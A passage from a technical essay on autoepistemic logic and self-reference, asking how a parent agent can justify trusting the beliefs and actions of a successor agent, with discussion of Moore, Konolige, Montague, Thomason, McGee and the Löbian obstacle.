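4. a∧W(a)→G and b∧W(b)→G. (If it does an action that would work, G comes about.)

Suppose the parent does not believe W(b). It then believes ¬BW(b) and infers by premise 3 that the successor will not do b. This time nothing follows about W(b), since the numbers in the file are right or wrong whether or not anyone copies them. The parent can still have no opinion about W(b). It infers a from ¬b and a∨b, and then G from a and W(a).

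If the parent believed W(b), the report would contain BW(b) and none of the premises would support W(b), so that belief set would fail the test. There is therefore exactly one expansion, which contains G, and the parent approves the successor without assuming self-trust as a premise.

The parent can now complete the argument that the proof-based parent could not. Whichever action the successor takes, it believes that the action would work. By the self-trust schema, the action would work, so G comes about. But the parent doesn't need the schema, because it can infer without it that the successor will do a and that a works. It believes "if I believe W(a), then W(a)" because it already believes W(a), and it believes "if I believe W(b), then W(b)" because it already knows that neither agent believes W(b).

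Adding the self-trust premise BW(b)→W(b) would do harm here. The expansion just described would survive, but there would also be a second one, in which the parent believes W(b) only because it believes W(b). In that second expansion, the successor may copy from the file. The logic gives no reason to prefer the first, more cautious expansion.

The parent's success still leaves the successor some freedom. If there is a third action c, writing 6 and 2, which the parent also knows to work, then the parent believes a∨c without believing either a or c. It therefore approves the successor without predicting which action the successor will take. But the successor chooses only among actions the parent has already examined and accepted.

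### Trusting thoughts that one has not worked out

The Vingean principle requires an agent to reason about its successor without first working out what the successor will think. Reasoning this way is called Vingean reflection. One reason for the principle, given in *A Simple Model of the Loebstacle*, is that a parent cannot rule out a bad decision by modeling its successor's decisions directly, unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent.

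The parent in the two-action example models its successor directly. It knows the successor's beliefs because they are its own, and it has already settled for each action whether those beliefs include "this would work". Since a stable set is closed under logic, a successor with the same stable set cannot discover anything the parent doesn't already believe. The parent might want such a successor to carry out an action in another place, but it would have no use for the successor's thinking.

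Suppose a parent with limited time has the premises but has not worked out all their consequences, and builds a faster successor to do so. The successor may find an argument for W(b) that the parent has missed, so the parent cannot infer "the successor doesn't believe W(b)" from its own failure to find one. The parent does not accept W(b) either, so neither half of the two-case proof of self-trust is available. It has to assume "if the successor believes W(b), then W(b)". Self-trust in a stable set comes from knowing everything one believes, and this parent builds a successor because it lacks that knowledge.

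Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, met the same difficulty in a setting with no proofs or stable sets. Their agents can modify themselves and follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In one version of the theory, the agent makes a single calculation to choose a complete policy, which lists an action for every possible observation. If a policy's expected value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it.

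Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying. One calculation fixes every action, so there aren't really two decision-makers, one trusting the other. The introspective parent and its copy are similar, since one belief set determines which actions both accept.

Demski and colleagues prefer a version in which the agent chooses one response at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, but such an agent can miss the best plan. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, even though pressing green both times would earn more.

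To exclude such cases, they assume that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered alone. They can then prove again that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They admit, however, that the agent's trust now comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. Adding self-trust as a premise has the same weakness, because it assumes most of the desired conclusion and the parent's trust isn't based on anything it knows about how the successor reasons.

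### A successor that learns something new

Even a parent that has worked out all the consequences of its premises can have a reason to build a successor, because the successor may observe things the parent cannot. The two agents then no longer have the same beliefs.

TU Dresden's lecture slides *Autoepistemic Logic* (2017) give an example similar to Moore's older-brother example, in which I conclude that the Rolling Stones are not playing in Newcastle next week because otherwise I would have heard about it.

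Suppose a parent reasons in this way and sends a successor to Newcastle. It expects the successor to look for a hotel room on arrival, since there should be plenty of rooms without a concert. On the way, the successor sees a poster for the concert. It stops believing that a room will be easy to find, comes to believe that it must book ahead, and does so. A good successor should do this, but the parent was wrong about both what its successor would believe and what it would not believe.

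Write Bₛφ for "the successor believes φ" and keep Bφ for the parent. The parent now needs Bₛφ→φ, and only half of the two-case proof carries over:

1. If the parent believes φ, it believes Bₛφ→φ, whatever the successor may think.
2. If the parent does not believe φ, it knows that it doesn't, so it believes ¬Bφ. But it needs ¬Bₛφ, which does not follow, because the successor may have learned something that supports φ.

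The parent trusts its successor on every claim the parent already believes. It has no general reason to trust the successor on other claims, which are the ones it built the successor to investigate.

In the two-action example, the successor might misread a digit in the file and conclude that b would work. The parent cannot rule this out. If we replace B with Bₛ in premise 3, all the premises would be true in that situation but G would be false, so the parent does not believe G.

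The parent could add the premise BₛW(b)→W(b), "if the successor believes that b would work, then it would". G then follows, whichever action the successor takes. This premise avoids the bad effects of assuming self-trust because, for the parent, BₛW(b) is an ordinary fact about the world, like the contents of the file, so believing W(b) does not help to justify W(b). Since none of the premises now mentions the parent's own beliefs, the parent has exactly one expansion, by Marek's result. Autoepistemic logic is thus compatible with trust in a better-informed successor, but all the trust comes from the added premise, and the parent would need to find evidence for that premise elsewhere.

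Moore's guarantee could provide that evidence only if the parent knew that everything the successor will learn is true and rechecked the premises it hands down. The guarantee is that the successor's beliefs are all true if they form an expansion of true premises. "If the Stones were playing, I would have heard" may be true of a parent that follows the music press and false of a successor that gets no news. When the parent copies this premise into the successor, "I" now refers to the successor, so a successor with exactly the same list of premises can start out with a false one.

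If the successor could learn only a few things, the parent can work out in advance which expansion the successor would reach after learning each one, and check the actions it would then accept. In the Newcastle case, the successor either sees a poster or doesn't, and the parent can approve a successor that books ahead in only one of those cases. This is sound if the premises also hold for the successor. But the parent has then drawn up a table of observations and actions, much like the policies of Demski and colleagues, and has again done the successor's reasoning for it.

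### A claim about every action

With two actions, the parent can write out each instance of self-trust separately. A successor that searches through all pairs of numbers has infinitely many possible actions. Its parent needs one statement that covers them all:

∀x(BW(x)→W(x)), "for every action x, if I believe that x would work, then x would work".

If the parent and its successor share beliefs, this would let the parent infer G from "the successor will do some action that it believes would work", without knowing which action.

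The self-trust schema supplies only a separate conditional for each action. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these conditionals, and the successor might take an action that none of them covers.

The general statement also binds a variable outside B and uses it inside B, which is the form that led Moore to leave "for every" out of his language. Logicians call this quantifying-in, and Konolige also excludes it when he extends his results to languages with "for every". Quantifying-in is a problem here because an agent's beliefs about an action depend on how the action is described. Suppose that the two numbers in the old file happen to be 2 and 6. Copying them in then has the same effect on the registers as writing 2 and 6, so in that respect the two are the same action. The parent believes that writing 2 and 6 would work and has no opinion about copying from the file.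 BW(x) has no clear meaning until we decide whether the parent believes, of this one action, that it would work.

One answer is to give each action a standard name, such as the pair of numbers that ends up in the registers, and to count only what the agent believes under that name. Suppose every world in the agent's collection of Moore's possible worlds then contains the same actions with the same names. Whatever the agent believes is true in all of these worlds, so in each world every action it believes would work does work. The agent therefore believes the general statement ∀x(BW(x)→W(x)).

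There are other ways to add "for every" to the logic. Yuan, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, proposed a semantics for autoepistemic theories with quantifiers, based on the principle that a rational agent should minimize positive introspection and maximize negative introspection. So quantification complicates the argument but does not defeat it.

With standard names, the successor must also know its action by the right name. If it decides to "copy the numbers from the file" without having read them, a belief about writing 2 and 6 gives it no reason to copy them. The general statement also still concerns only the parent's current beliefs. The parent accepts the statement because its collection of worlds already determines, for each of the infinitely many actions, whether the parent believes that the action would work. The statement does not apply to a successor that has learned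 something new, because that successor has a different collection of worlds.

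## What happens when beliefs can refer to themselves?

Moore's agent cannot form a sentence about its own belief in that same sentence, because B attaches only to a complete formula. A parent that inspects its successor's program needs a richer language, because the program takes in sentences, stores them and marks some as accepted, and the parent has to be able to name, alter and count those sentences. Making B a predicate of code numbers, like □, gives the parent this ability. Bφ then means "the sentence with φ's code number is among the agent's beliefs". But the diagonal lemma now applies to B, so the agent can form self-referential sentences whether or not its designer wanted them.

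Perlis's *Languages with Self-Reference II* (1988) gives a simple example of a false belief about one's own beliefs. An agent has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. The agent can avoid this error by not adopting the belief. But when beliefs can refer to themselves, there is a sentence for which not adopting it is no better than adopting it.

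### A sentence that the agent can neither believe nor leave out

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γ for which γ ↔ ¬Bγ is provable. Roughly, γ amounts to "I do not believe this very sentence". Take γ ↔ ¬Bγ as the agent's only premise and check the possible belief sets T against Moore's definition of an expansion:

- Suppose that γ is not in T. The report on T then includes ¬Bγ, and γ follows from the premise. So γ is in T after all.
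- Suppose that γ is in T. The report then includes Bγ, and ¬γ follows. So T contains both γ and ¬γ, and is inconsistent.

This leaves only the inconsistent T, which contains every sentence. Its report contains only the statement, for each sentence, that the agent believes it. These statements are consistent with the premise, so together they do not entail every sentence, and this T is not an expansion either. The premise therefore has no expansion.

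Moore's premise ¬Bp→p had no expansion either, but his agent has that premise only if someone supplies it or the successor's rule of action implies it. The equivalence γ ↔ ¬Bγ follows from elementary arithmetic, so any agent that accepts elementary arithmetic and has a belief predicate also accepts this equivalence. Such an agent has no consistent expansion, whatever its other premises are.

No consistent stable set can contain the equivalence, because the argument uses only logic and the two kinds of introspection. More generally, Perlis calls a theory fully introspective if it proves Bφ for each of its theorems φ and ¬Bφ for every other sentence, and he proves that any such theory with enough self-reference is inconsistent. He does not think this is necessarily a negative result, since commonsense reasoners may well be inconsistent. But it is a negative result for an agent that builds successors,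 because an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes that every action would work.

The corresponding sentence for provability is harmless because PA leaves it undecided. Let g be a sentence for which PA proves g ↔ ¬□g. If PA proved g, it would prove □g by necessitation and ¬□g from the equivalence, so PA does not prove g if it is consistent. PA also does not prove ¬g, provided that it never proves that some number has a property while refuting that property for each number in turn. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

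PA can leave g undecided because it doesn't have to prove ¬□g when it fails to prove g. Negative introspection, however, requires the agent to believe ¬□γ whenever it doesn't believe γ. This rule gave the agent its self-trust, but it also makes the agent inconsistent when the language contains γ.

### Four assumptions that cannot all hold

One might hope to keep self-trust by getting it from some other source than negative introspection. Two theorems rule this out. Richard Montague proved the first, which concerns necessity and knowledge, in *Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1963). Richmond Thomason adapted it to belief in *A Note on Syntactical Treatments of Modality* (1980). The version that matters here makes four assumptions about a set of beliefs:

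- It is closed under classical logic.
- It contains γ ↔ ¬Bγ.
- It contains the self-trust schema.
- Whenever it contains φ, it also contains Bφ.

The agent then believes each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ ¬Bγ | self-reference |
| 2 | Bγ→γ | self-trust |
| 3 | γ | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Bγ | 3 and positive introspection |

Line 3 follows because Bγ would imply γ by line 2 and ¬γ by line 1. So Bγ is false, and by line 1 γ is true. But lines 1 and 3 give ¬Bγ, which contradicts line 4.

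The proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at its beliefs. It doesn't assume that the agent will keep them when it gets a new premise, so it applies to nonmonotonic reasoners too. It also doesn't assume that a program could list them, so it covers idealised agents that no computer could run. Its assumptions are weaker than those of Löb's theorem, which requires the agent to believe general principles about its own beliefs, such as Bφ→BBφ. This proof requires only that the agent in fact believes Bφ whenever it believes φ, and the only instance of self-trust it uses is the one for γ.

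Montague's theorem, as Perlis states it, is that a theory of what someone knows is inconsistent if it contains some arithmetic and every sentence of the form "if φ is known, then φ", and proves that φ is known whenever it proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a variant that replaces the last rule with narrower assumptions: the theorems of arithmetic are knowable, each instance of "what is knowable is true" is itself knowable, and so is whatever follows from knowable sentences. The proof derives the self-referential sentence and then repeats the derivation with "it is knowable that" in front of every line. Limiting an agent's introspection to arithmetic and the schema "what is knowable is true" therefore does not avoid the inconsistency.

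Thomason's theorem extends Montague's result to beliefs, which, unlike knowledge, needn't be true. Thomason assumes that the agent *believes* each instance of Bφ→φ, but not that the instances are true. He also assumes positive introspection, belief in all logical truths and closure under implication. The agent then works through the same four lines in its own reasoning and ends up believing everything. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (Cross 2001) summarizes the theorem as showing that an ideal believer with consistent beliefs cannot accept even Robinson's arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA. Cross argues for a similar result about agents whose beliefs are not closed under logic, though he has since published corrections to the formulation of that result.

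Suppose a designer requires consistency and the full self-trust schema, and gives up positive introspection. Lines 1 to 3 still hold, so the agent believes γ, and by line 1 it also believes that it does not believe γ (¬Bγ). Since it does believe γ, both ¬Bγ and γ are false. Bγ→γ then has a true condition and a false conclusion, so the agent's self-trust is false for the sentence used in the proof.

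Such agents exist, at least in theory. The simplest one is consistent but would not be useful to build. It accepts arithmetic and believes that it has no beliefs. It accepts every instance of Bφ→φ because it thinks Bφ is always false.

In Moore's language, an agent with true premises also has true self-trust. But once γ is available, no consistent agent that accepts arithmetic and classical logic can have self-trust that is both complete and true.

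The contradiction also depends on each of the other assumptions. PA meets all the assumptions except self-trust, and Moore's stable sets meet all except self-reference. Giving up classical logic, for instance by adding a third truth value, can block line 3.

### Ahrenbach's two logics

Ahrenbach reaches the same verdict on KD45, the standard logic of belief, by way of Löb's theorem. The name lists its axioms: distribution (K), consistency (D), positive introspection (4) and negative introspection (5). With necessitation and self-referential sentences, K and 4 are enough for Löb's theorem. He then argues as follows:

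1. By axiom D, the agent does not believe a contradiction: ¬B⊥.
2. So B⊥→⊥ is a theorem, because its condition is false.
3. By necessitation, B(B⊥→⊥) is a theorem.
4. By Löb's theorem, so is B⊥, which contradicts step 1.

An agent that merely believes its own beliefs to be consistent, and has positive introspection as a general principle, ends up with inconsistent beliefs even without negative introspection. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in the standard logics of knowledge. KD45 also fails by Thomason's argument, since negative introspection makes B(Bφ→φ) a theorem for every φ.

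He avoids this problem by dropping positive introspection. He calls a logic "Löb-safe" if each of its operators either fails one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or allows contradictory beliefs. In both of his logics, the knowledge operator K obeys distribution, the truth axiom Kφ→φ, and necessitation (if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ).

But Montague's argument does not use positive introspection. Let κ be the sentence "I do not know this sentence", so that κ ↔ ¬Kκ is a theorem. If Kκ held, the truth axiom would give κ, and the equivalence would give ¬κ. So ¬Kκ is a theorem, and therefore κ is too. By necessitation, Kκ is also a theorem, which contradicts ¬Kκ. Both logics are therefore inconsistent if they contain the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach refuses to give up.

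Ahrenbach's safety proof misses this because he checks only for Löb's theorem, and does so in ordinary possible-worlds models. In these models, κ can't consistently be true or false. Because whatever the agent knows is true, it can never rule out the world it is in. If κ were false at some world, the agent would know κ there, so κ would also be true there. κ must therefore be true at every world. But then the agent knows κ at every world, which makes κ false. The models show that the axioms are consistent in a language without self-reference, but so is S5, which Ahrenbach rejects.

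The knowledge operator therefore can't satisfy both the truth axiom and necessitation. Ahrenbach considers dropping the truth axiom to keep Löb's theorem, but rejects this because it would break with the whole history of Western thought about knowledge. Perlis shows how to drop necessitation instead. He takes belief to be provability, which obeys necessitation but lacks self-trust, and defines "I know φ" as "I believe φ, and φ is true", using a truth predicate weak enough to avoid the liar paradox. The truth axiom then holds for knowledge. Such an agent can prove that it knows "the cat is on the mat or it isn't", but Perlis's theory doesn't guarantee that it can prove that it knows the corresponding statement about γ.

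This repair is consistent but of little use to a parent. The parent can now believe that everything its successor knows is true, which holds by definition. But the successor acts on its beliefs, and it cannot tell which of them are knowledge. Perlis observes that an agent can refer to its true beliefs in general but cannot separate them from the false ones, because it stops believing anything it recognises as false.

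Ahrenbach's belief operator does better, because the principles it obeys when considered apart from K (distribution, consistency and necessitation) are compatible with self-reference. The truth predicate of FS, a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987, obeys the same three principles, and FS contains self-referential sentences because it extends arithmetic. *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth* describes FS as consistent, so if we read "true" as "believed", we have a consistent theory of belief.

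Adding general self-trust destroys this consistency. If the agent believes every instance of Bφ→φ, then these are all theorems:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(γ ↔ ¬Bγ) | necessitation on the equivalence |
| 2 | B(Bγ→γ) | general self-trust |
| 3 | Bγ | 1 and 2, by distribution |
| 4 | ¬γ | 3 and the equivalence |
| 5 | B¬γ | necessitation on 4 |

By lines 3 and 5, the agent believes both γ and ¬γ, which the consistency axiom forbids. So Ahrenbach's agents lack general self-trust and cannot acquire it.

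### Trust about the world, one successor at a time

The parent may not need general self-trust. It wants to know whether the numbers in the registers are right, and γ is not about registers. Suppose we limit the schema to belief-free sentences, meaning those in which B does not occur. Perlis proves that if a theory is consistent, does not contain B, and meets his conditions on self-reference, it stays consistent when we add Bφ→φ for every belief-free sentence φ. His proof takes a model of the original theory and lets B hold of exactly the sentences that are true in it, which makes every instance of the restricted schema true.

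His extended theory is weak on introspection, however, since it guarantees Bφ only for theorems φ of the original theory. He left open how much self-trust is compatible with a stronger rule, under which the agent proves Bφ exactly when it proves φ. FS seems to answer this question for sentences of arithmetic. It obeys the stronger rule and also proves "if φ is true, then φ" for every sentence φ of arithmetic, including those it cannot decide.

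This restricted trust also extends to later generations. Suppose the agent accepts Bφ→φ for some belief-free φ. Necessitation gives B(Bφ→φ), and distribution then gives BBφ→Bφ. Combining this with Bφ→φ gives BBφ→φ. If the agent and all its successors have the same beliefs, it can read this as "if my successor believes that its own successor believes φ, then φ". It can repeat the derivation for any finite number of generations.

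That is more than a proof-based parent can have and clearly less than γ. But the parent also wanted a line of successors with no fixed end.

### A line of successors that never ends

In *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985), Vann McGee proved a theorem about truth predicates that applies equally to belief. Suppose that an agent accepts arithmetic, believes Bφ whenever it believes φ, and believes that its beliefs are consistent and closed under implication. FS satisfies these principles. McGee adds the principle that if the agent believes φ(n) for each number n, then it believes "for every n, φ(n)". He shows that the agent's beliefs must then be ω-inconsistent. For some property, the agent believes that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, yet also believes that some number lacks it.

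His argument needs no self-trust. Write Bⁿσ for σ with n copies of B in front of it, and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence σ equivalent to "for some n of at least 1, Bⁿσ is false". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that σ is false. Then Bⁿσ is true for every n, so in particular I believe σ.
2. Since BBσ, BBBσ and so on are also true, I believe each of the sentences Bσ, BBσ and so on. By the principle about "for every", I believe that Bⁿσ is true for every n. But this is equivalent to ¬σ, so I believe ¬σ.
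3. I would then believe both σ and ¬σ, and my beliefs are consistent. So σ is true.

Once the agent concludes σ, it believes Bσ, BBσ and every further sentence in the series. But σ implies that at least one sentence in the series is false, so the agent also believes that one of them is false.

For a line of agents with the same beliefs, we can read each further B as one more successor. The parent believes that its successor accepts σ, that its successor believes the next one accepts σ, and so on for each particular generation. It also believes that this chain breaks somewhere, but checking any particular generation will not reveal the break. The endless line of agents in the procrastination paradox had a similar problem.

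Stern (2017) shows in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* that McGee's theorem can be derived from Löb's, and credits Hannes Leitgeb with much the same point in 2001. An informal reason for the connection is that belief at every depth regains positive introspection, the property that Ahrenbach removed. Suppose the agent believes φ, believes that it believes φ, and so on without end. By the principle about "for every", it then believes that it believes φ at every depth, although it may not have positive introspection for B in general.

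This problem does not affect a line with a fixed number of successors, and σ is an artificial sentence that no plan for filling registers would mention. FS is ω-inconsistent, yet all its theorems about ordinary arithmetic are true. The damage seems to be limited to the agent's beliefs about belief, but these include the claim that every successor in the line will accept the plan, which a parent needs if trust is to continue indefinitely.

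The parent could avoid McGee's proof by giving up the principle about "for every", but then it could not combine its approval of each generation into approval of the whole line. It would also lose the earlier solution to the problem of infinitely many actions. In that solution, every world in the agent's collection contained the same things under the same standard names, and the principle holds for any such collection. If the named things are the ordinary numbers, ω-inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true in any world of this kind, so an agent with self-reference that meets McGee's conditions would have no worlds left in its collection.

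Another idea is to give each agent its own belief predicate, B₀ for the parent, B₁ for its successor and so on, and to let each agent refer only to the beliefs of later ones, never to its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of layering blocks the liar paradox, but it must also have a lowest layer to block paradoxes without circular reference. Stephen Yablo found such a paradox in an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. No sentence refers to itself, but there is no consistent way to call them true or untrue.

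Yablo's list has a counterpart for successors. Let Yᵢ be the sentence "no agent after agent i believes its own Y sentence". Suppose that all the agents reason alike, that each knows this, and that each trusts every later one. Agent i assumes that some later agent j believes Yⱼ. By trust, Yⱼ is true, so agent j+1 does not believe Yⱼ₊₁. But agent j+1 reasons as agent j does, so it does believe Yⱼ₊₁. From this contradiction, agent i concludes that no later agent believes its own Y sentence, which is Yᵢ. But agent i also knows that every later agent can reach its own Y sentence in the same way, so it must also reject Yᵢ.

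The argument that raised every index by one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite sequence of theories has the same structure. The argument fails if there is a last agent, because its final step needs a later one. But a line of agents with a last member is the ladder of theories again, with one belief predicate for each theory.

### Could a useful agent do without these sentences?

Designers don't build agents to reason about γ, so if only such sentences cause trouble, a designer might exclude them and keep Moore's logic. The usual way is to return to treating B as an operator on formulas instead of a predicate of sentences. Grim (1993) quotes Montague and Hilary Putnam in favour of this solution for necessity, but calls the received view of predicates and operators "at least seriously incomplete".

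Perlis shows that an operator avoids inconsistency only if the language around it has limited expressive power. An agent that understands language should be able to grasp a remark such as "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known whom you meant", which requires it to describe replacing one expression with another in any sentence. Perlis adds a device for this to S5, the standard logic of knowledge. Although he uses a cautious version that is consistent in ordinary logic, it makes S5 inconsistent. The proof constructs a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence" and continues as Montague's does. The choice between operator and predicate therefore matters less than whether the agent can describe and alter its own sentences.

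An agent that can refer to its own beliefs can usefully doubt whether all of them are true. Perlis's earlier paper, *Languages with Self Reference I*, describes a reasoner that believes something, later learns that it is false, and remembers having believed it. The reasoner can conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false at the time and may well be false now. Moore's agent could not state this doubt. A parent that hands its goal to a successor should be able to consider that some belief it is passing on may be mistaken, without knowing which.

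Ahrenbach's argument for self-reference is weaker. He points out that game theorists rely on common knowledge and define it in terms of itself, so that φ is common knowledge when φ is true and everybody knows that φ is common knowledge. But this definition refers to itself under "knows" without a negation, while the troublesome sentences, γ and κ, say that the agent does *not* believe or know them. A logic can allow definitions like this one and exclude sentences like γ and κ, so the usefulness of common knowledge does not show that an agent needs γ.

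A more promising reply keeps γ in the language but does not extend self-trust to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that the principles behind Montague's theorem are consistent when applied only to "regular" sentences, which are translations of formulas from a logic with an operator. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later showed that the principles are also consistent for a larger class of sentences. Regular sentences can include beliefs about beliefs to any depth, so this restriction does not use up a layer with every successor.

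It excludes harmless sentences along with harmful ones. Saul Kripke's example is a pair of statements about the Watergate scandal. Nixon says that everything Jones says about it is true, and Jones says that most of what Nixon says about it is false. Each statement covers the other, but they produce a paradox only if everything else Jones has said is true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements are false. A parent agent and its successor could easily end up in the same position. The parent might believe that all its successor's conclusions about the plan are right, while the successor concludes that most of its parent's beliefs about the plan are out of date. Whether that is paradoxical depends on what else the two believe, so no rule about the form of sentences can separate the paradoxical cases from the harmless ones.

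The more serious difficulty is that the restriction depends on the symbol B, and an agent can describe a belief without using that symbol. If a program determines what the successor believes, and the parent has read that program, the parent can express "this program accepts φ" as a sentence of plain arithmetic, Acc(φ), that doesn't contain B. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence δ, also in plain arithmetic, for which δ ↔ ¬Acc(δ) is provable.

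Since δ is belief-free, restricted self-trust covers it. The parent knows that its successor believes whatever the program accepts, so it accepts Acc(δ)→δ, and by the reasoning of line 3 it concludes δ and ¬Acc(δ). If the parent runs the same program, the program does accept δ, so the parent now has a false belief about arithmetic. It makes this mistake even if it doesn't recognise the program as its own. FS avoids the problem only because nothing in it identifies its truth predicate with the output of a program. A parent that approves its successor by reading the successor's code has to make that identification.

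## When does trust produce the very belief it relies on?

Moore's language contains no self-referential sentences, so an agent that uses it avoids the contradictions caused by γ. But a belief can still support itself through a premise of the form Bp→p, "if I believe p, then p".

Suppose that this is the agent's only premise, and that it has no evidence about p. There are then two expansions. In the first, p supports itself through the report. The second does not contain p, and it is possible because ¬Bp makes the premise true whether or not p is true. The agent can therefore believe p or have no opinion about it, and both are rational by Moore's standard. Marek and Truszczyński write in *Modal logic for default reasoning* that p follows in the first case only because the agent chooses to assume that it knows p. A proof-based agent has no such choice, because if it proves □p→p, then by Löb's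 theorem it also proves p.

The implication "if I believe φ, then φ" is harmless as a conclusion, because the agent can derive it only when it already believes φ or knows that it doesn't. But if the agent assumes this as a premise, it can use the implication before anything has settled whether it believes φ, and the belief can then support itself.

If the whole schema is a premise, beliefs need no other support. For each φ in a stable set that contains the agent's other premises, the report includes Bφ, and the schema then yields φ. Every such set is therefore an expansion, even the inconsistent one. For example, an agent whose only other premise is "p or q" can believe p. Moore's agent may therefore believe anything, whereas a proof-based agent with the same schema has to prove everything.

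Konolige describes the result as a collapse into S5, which is monotonic. A new premise can now rule out stable sets but cannot add any, so it never removes a conclusion that the agent reaches in all its expansions.

### Beliefs that affect what they are about

Some self-supporting beliefs are reasonable. Denecker and colleagues give the placebo effect as an example. A patient who believes she is getting better becomes optimistic, and her optimism makes her get better. If p is "I am getting better", these two premises imply Bp→p. There are two expansions, one in which she believes she is getting better and one in which she has no opinion. Their other example is a scientist whose confidence that she can solve hard problems makes her happy and therefore relaxed, which helps her solve them. They think Moore's expansions may suit such cases.

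For the patient, Bp→p is true because her belief affects her body. The parent's premise BW(b)→W(b), "if I believe that copying from the file would work, then it would", has the same form, but the parent's belief doesn't affect the numbers in the file. If the numbers are wrong, adopting the belief makes the premise false. A belief can also make itself false, as when nobody presses a button because everyone believes that somebody else will.

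Moore's definition treats all these cases alike because the premise has the same form in each. A designer who wants to allow the patient's belief but exclude the others would need information about what each belief causes.

### The copier repairman

In Konolige's copier example, p means "the repairman has arrived" and q means "the copier works". The agent doesn't have to choose to believe p, because its premises ¬q and ¬Bp→q together imply Bp. The added premise Bp→p then yields p.

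Unlike the patient, this agent inferred Bp from its premises, so it doesn't need to take Bp from the report. A rule that only stops agents from taking Bp from the report would therefore allow this belief, even though nobody has checked whether the repairman is there.

### Degrees of groundedness

A belief is grounded if it can be derived from the premises without assuming that the agent already believes it. Moore's definition doesn't guarantee this, because it lets the agent use the whole report of what it does and doesn't believe in its derivations. Konolige compares three stricter kinds of expansion.

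An expansion is *moderately grounded* if it is also a minimal stable set for the premises, meaning that no other stable set containing the premises has belief-free sentences that form a proper subset of the expansion's. When the only premise is Bp→p, this condition rules out the expansion containing p, since the agent can satisfy the premise while believing less.

In an *ideally grounded* expansion, the agent may assume only that it does not believe certain belief-free sentences, and it must derive everything else. Konolige describes a family of systems that differ in the rules for these derivations. In the simplest, the agent uses ordinary logic and may infer Bφ only once it has derived φ or when its premises imply Bφ. Richer systems add general principles about belief, such as positive and negative introspection. The richest of the systems he recommends produces exactly the moderately grounded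 expansions. Adding the principle that the agent's beliefs are consistent makes no difference, so the agent can't use it to detect incoherence in them.

A *strongly grounded* expansion also excludes inferences from facts about the world to the agent's own beliefs, such as the step from ¬q to Bp in the copier example. Under a simple translation, these expansions correspond to those of Reiter's default logic.

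The table shows which definitions allow a belief that depends on self-trust. For ideally grounded expansions, it uses the simplest system.

| Premises | Belief | Moore | Moderately grounded | Ideally grounded | Strongly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bp→p alone | p | allowed | removed | removed | removed |
| Two actions, with BW(b)→W(b) | W(b) | allowed | allowed | removed | removed |
| Copier, with Bp→p | p | allowed | allowed | allowed | removed |
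| Bp→p and ¬Bp→p | p | allowed | allowed | allowed | removed |

The second row describes the parent whose successor might copy from the unread file. In the cautious expansion, the parent believes the successor will leave the file alone (¬b). In the wishful expansion, it believes W(b) and has no opinion about whether the successor will use the file. Neither set of beliefs about the world includes the other, so both are minimal, and moderate groundedness keeps both.

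The richest ideally grounded system even supplies the parent with an argument for the wishful expansion:

1. I don't believe that the successor will leave the file alone.
2. If I didn't believe W(b), I would know that I didn't, and I would conclude that the successor will leave the file alone.
3. So I believe W(b), and by self-trust W(b) is true.

This argument doesn't work in the simplest system, which lacks the general principle of negative introspection used in step 2. Only the cautious expansion remains, in which the parent still approves the successor.

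For an agent that builds successors, the choice between the simplest system and the richest matters. Konolige sees no practical difference between them, since he expects them to differ only on contrived premises, such as the pair B(p∧p)→p and ¬Bp→p. But the two-action parent's premises are not contrived, because they follow from the successor's rule of acting only on what it believes will work.

Strong groundedness removes all four beliefs, but in the last two rows it leaves the agent with no expansion. It also depends on how a designer writes the premises. As Marek and Truszczyński point out, the pair Bp→p and ¬Bp→p is logically equivalent to the single premise p. Yet only the agent with the single premise has a strongly grounded expansion. Marek and Truszczyński also object that a strongly grounded expansion may rest on only some of the agent's premises, and that different expansions may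 rest on different premises.

Their alternative, the *iterative expansion*, doesn't depend on how the premises are written. It requires the agent to derive p before using Bp, but lets it assume that it doesn't believe certain sentences about its own beliefs. These assumptions can bring self-support back. Suppose the only premise is ¬B¬Bp→p, "if I don't believe that I don't believe p, then p". An agent that believes p doesn't believe ¬Bp, so it may assume ¬B¬Bp and derive p. For a fully introspective agent, ¬B¬Bp amounts to Bp, so the belief supports itself again. Konolige's simplest system excludes this case because it only lets the agent assume that it doesn't believe certain belief-free sentences.

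These stricter definitions can only remove expansions. They don't help an agent whose premises have no expansion in Moore's sense.

### Building beliefs from below

Moore's definition can be used to check a finished set of beliefs, but it doesn't describe how an agent could arrive at one. An obvious procedure is to start with no beliefs, draw conclusions, update the report and repeat. Denecker and colleagues show how this can go wrong with three premises: p, ¬Bp→q and Bq→q. In the first round the agent accepts p, but its report doesn't yet include p, so it also infers q from the second premise. In the next round the report includes p, so the second premise no longer supports q. But the report now includes q as well, so the agent still infers q from the third premise, and its only reason for q is that it already believed q.

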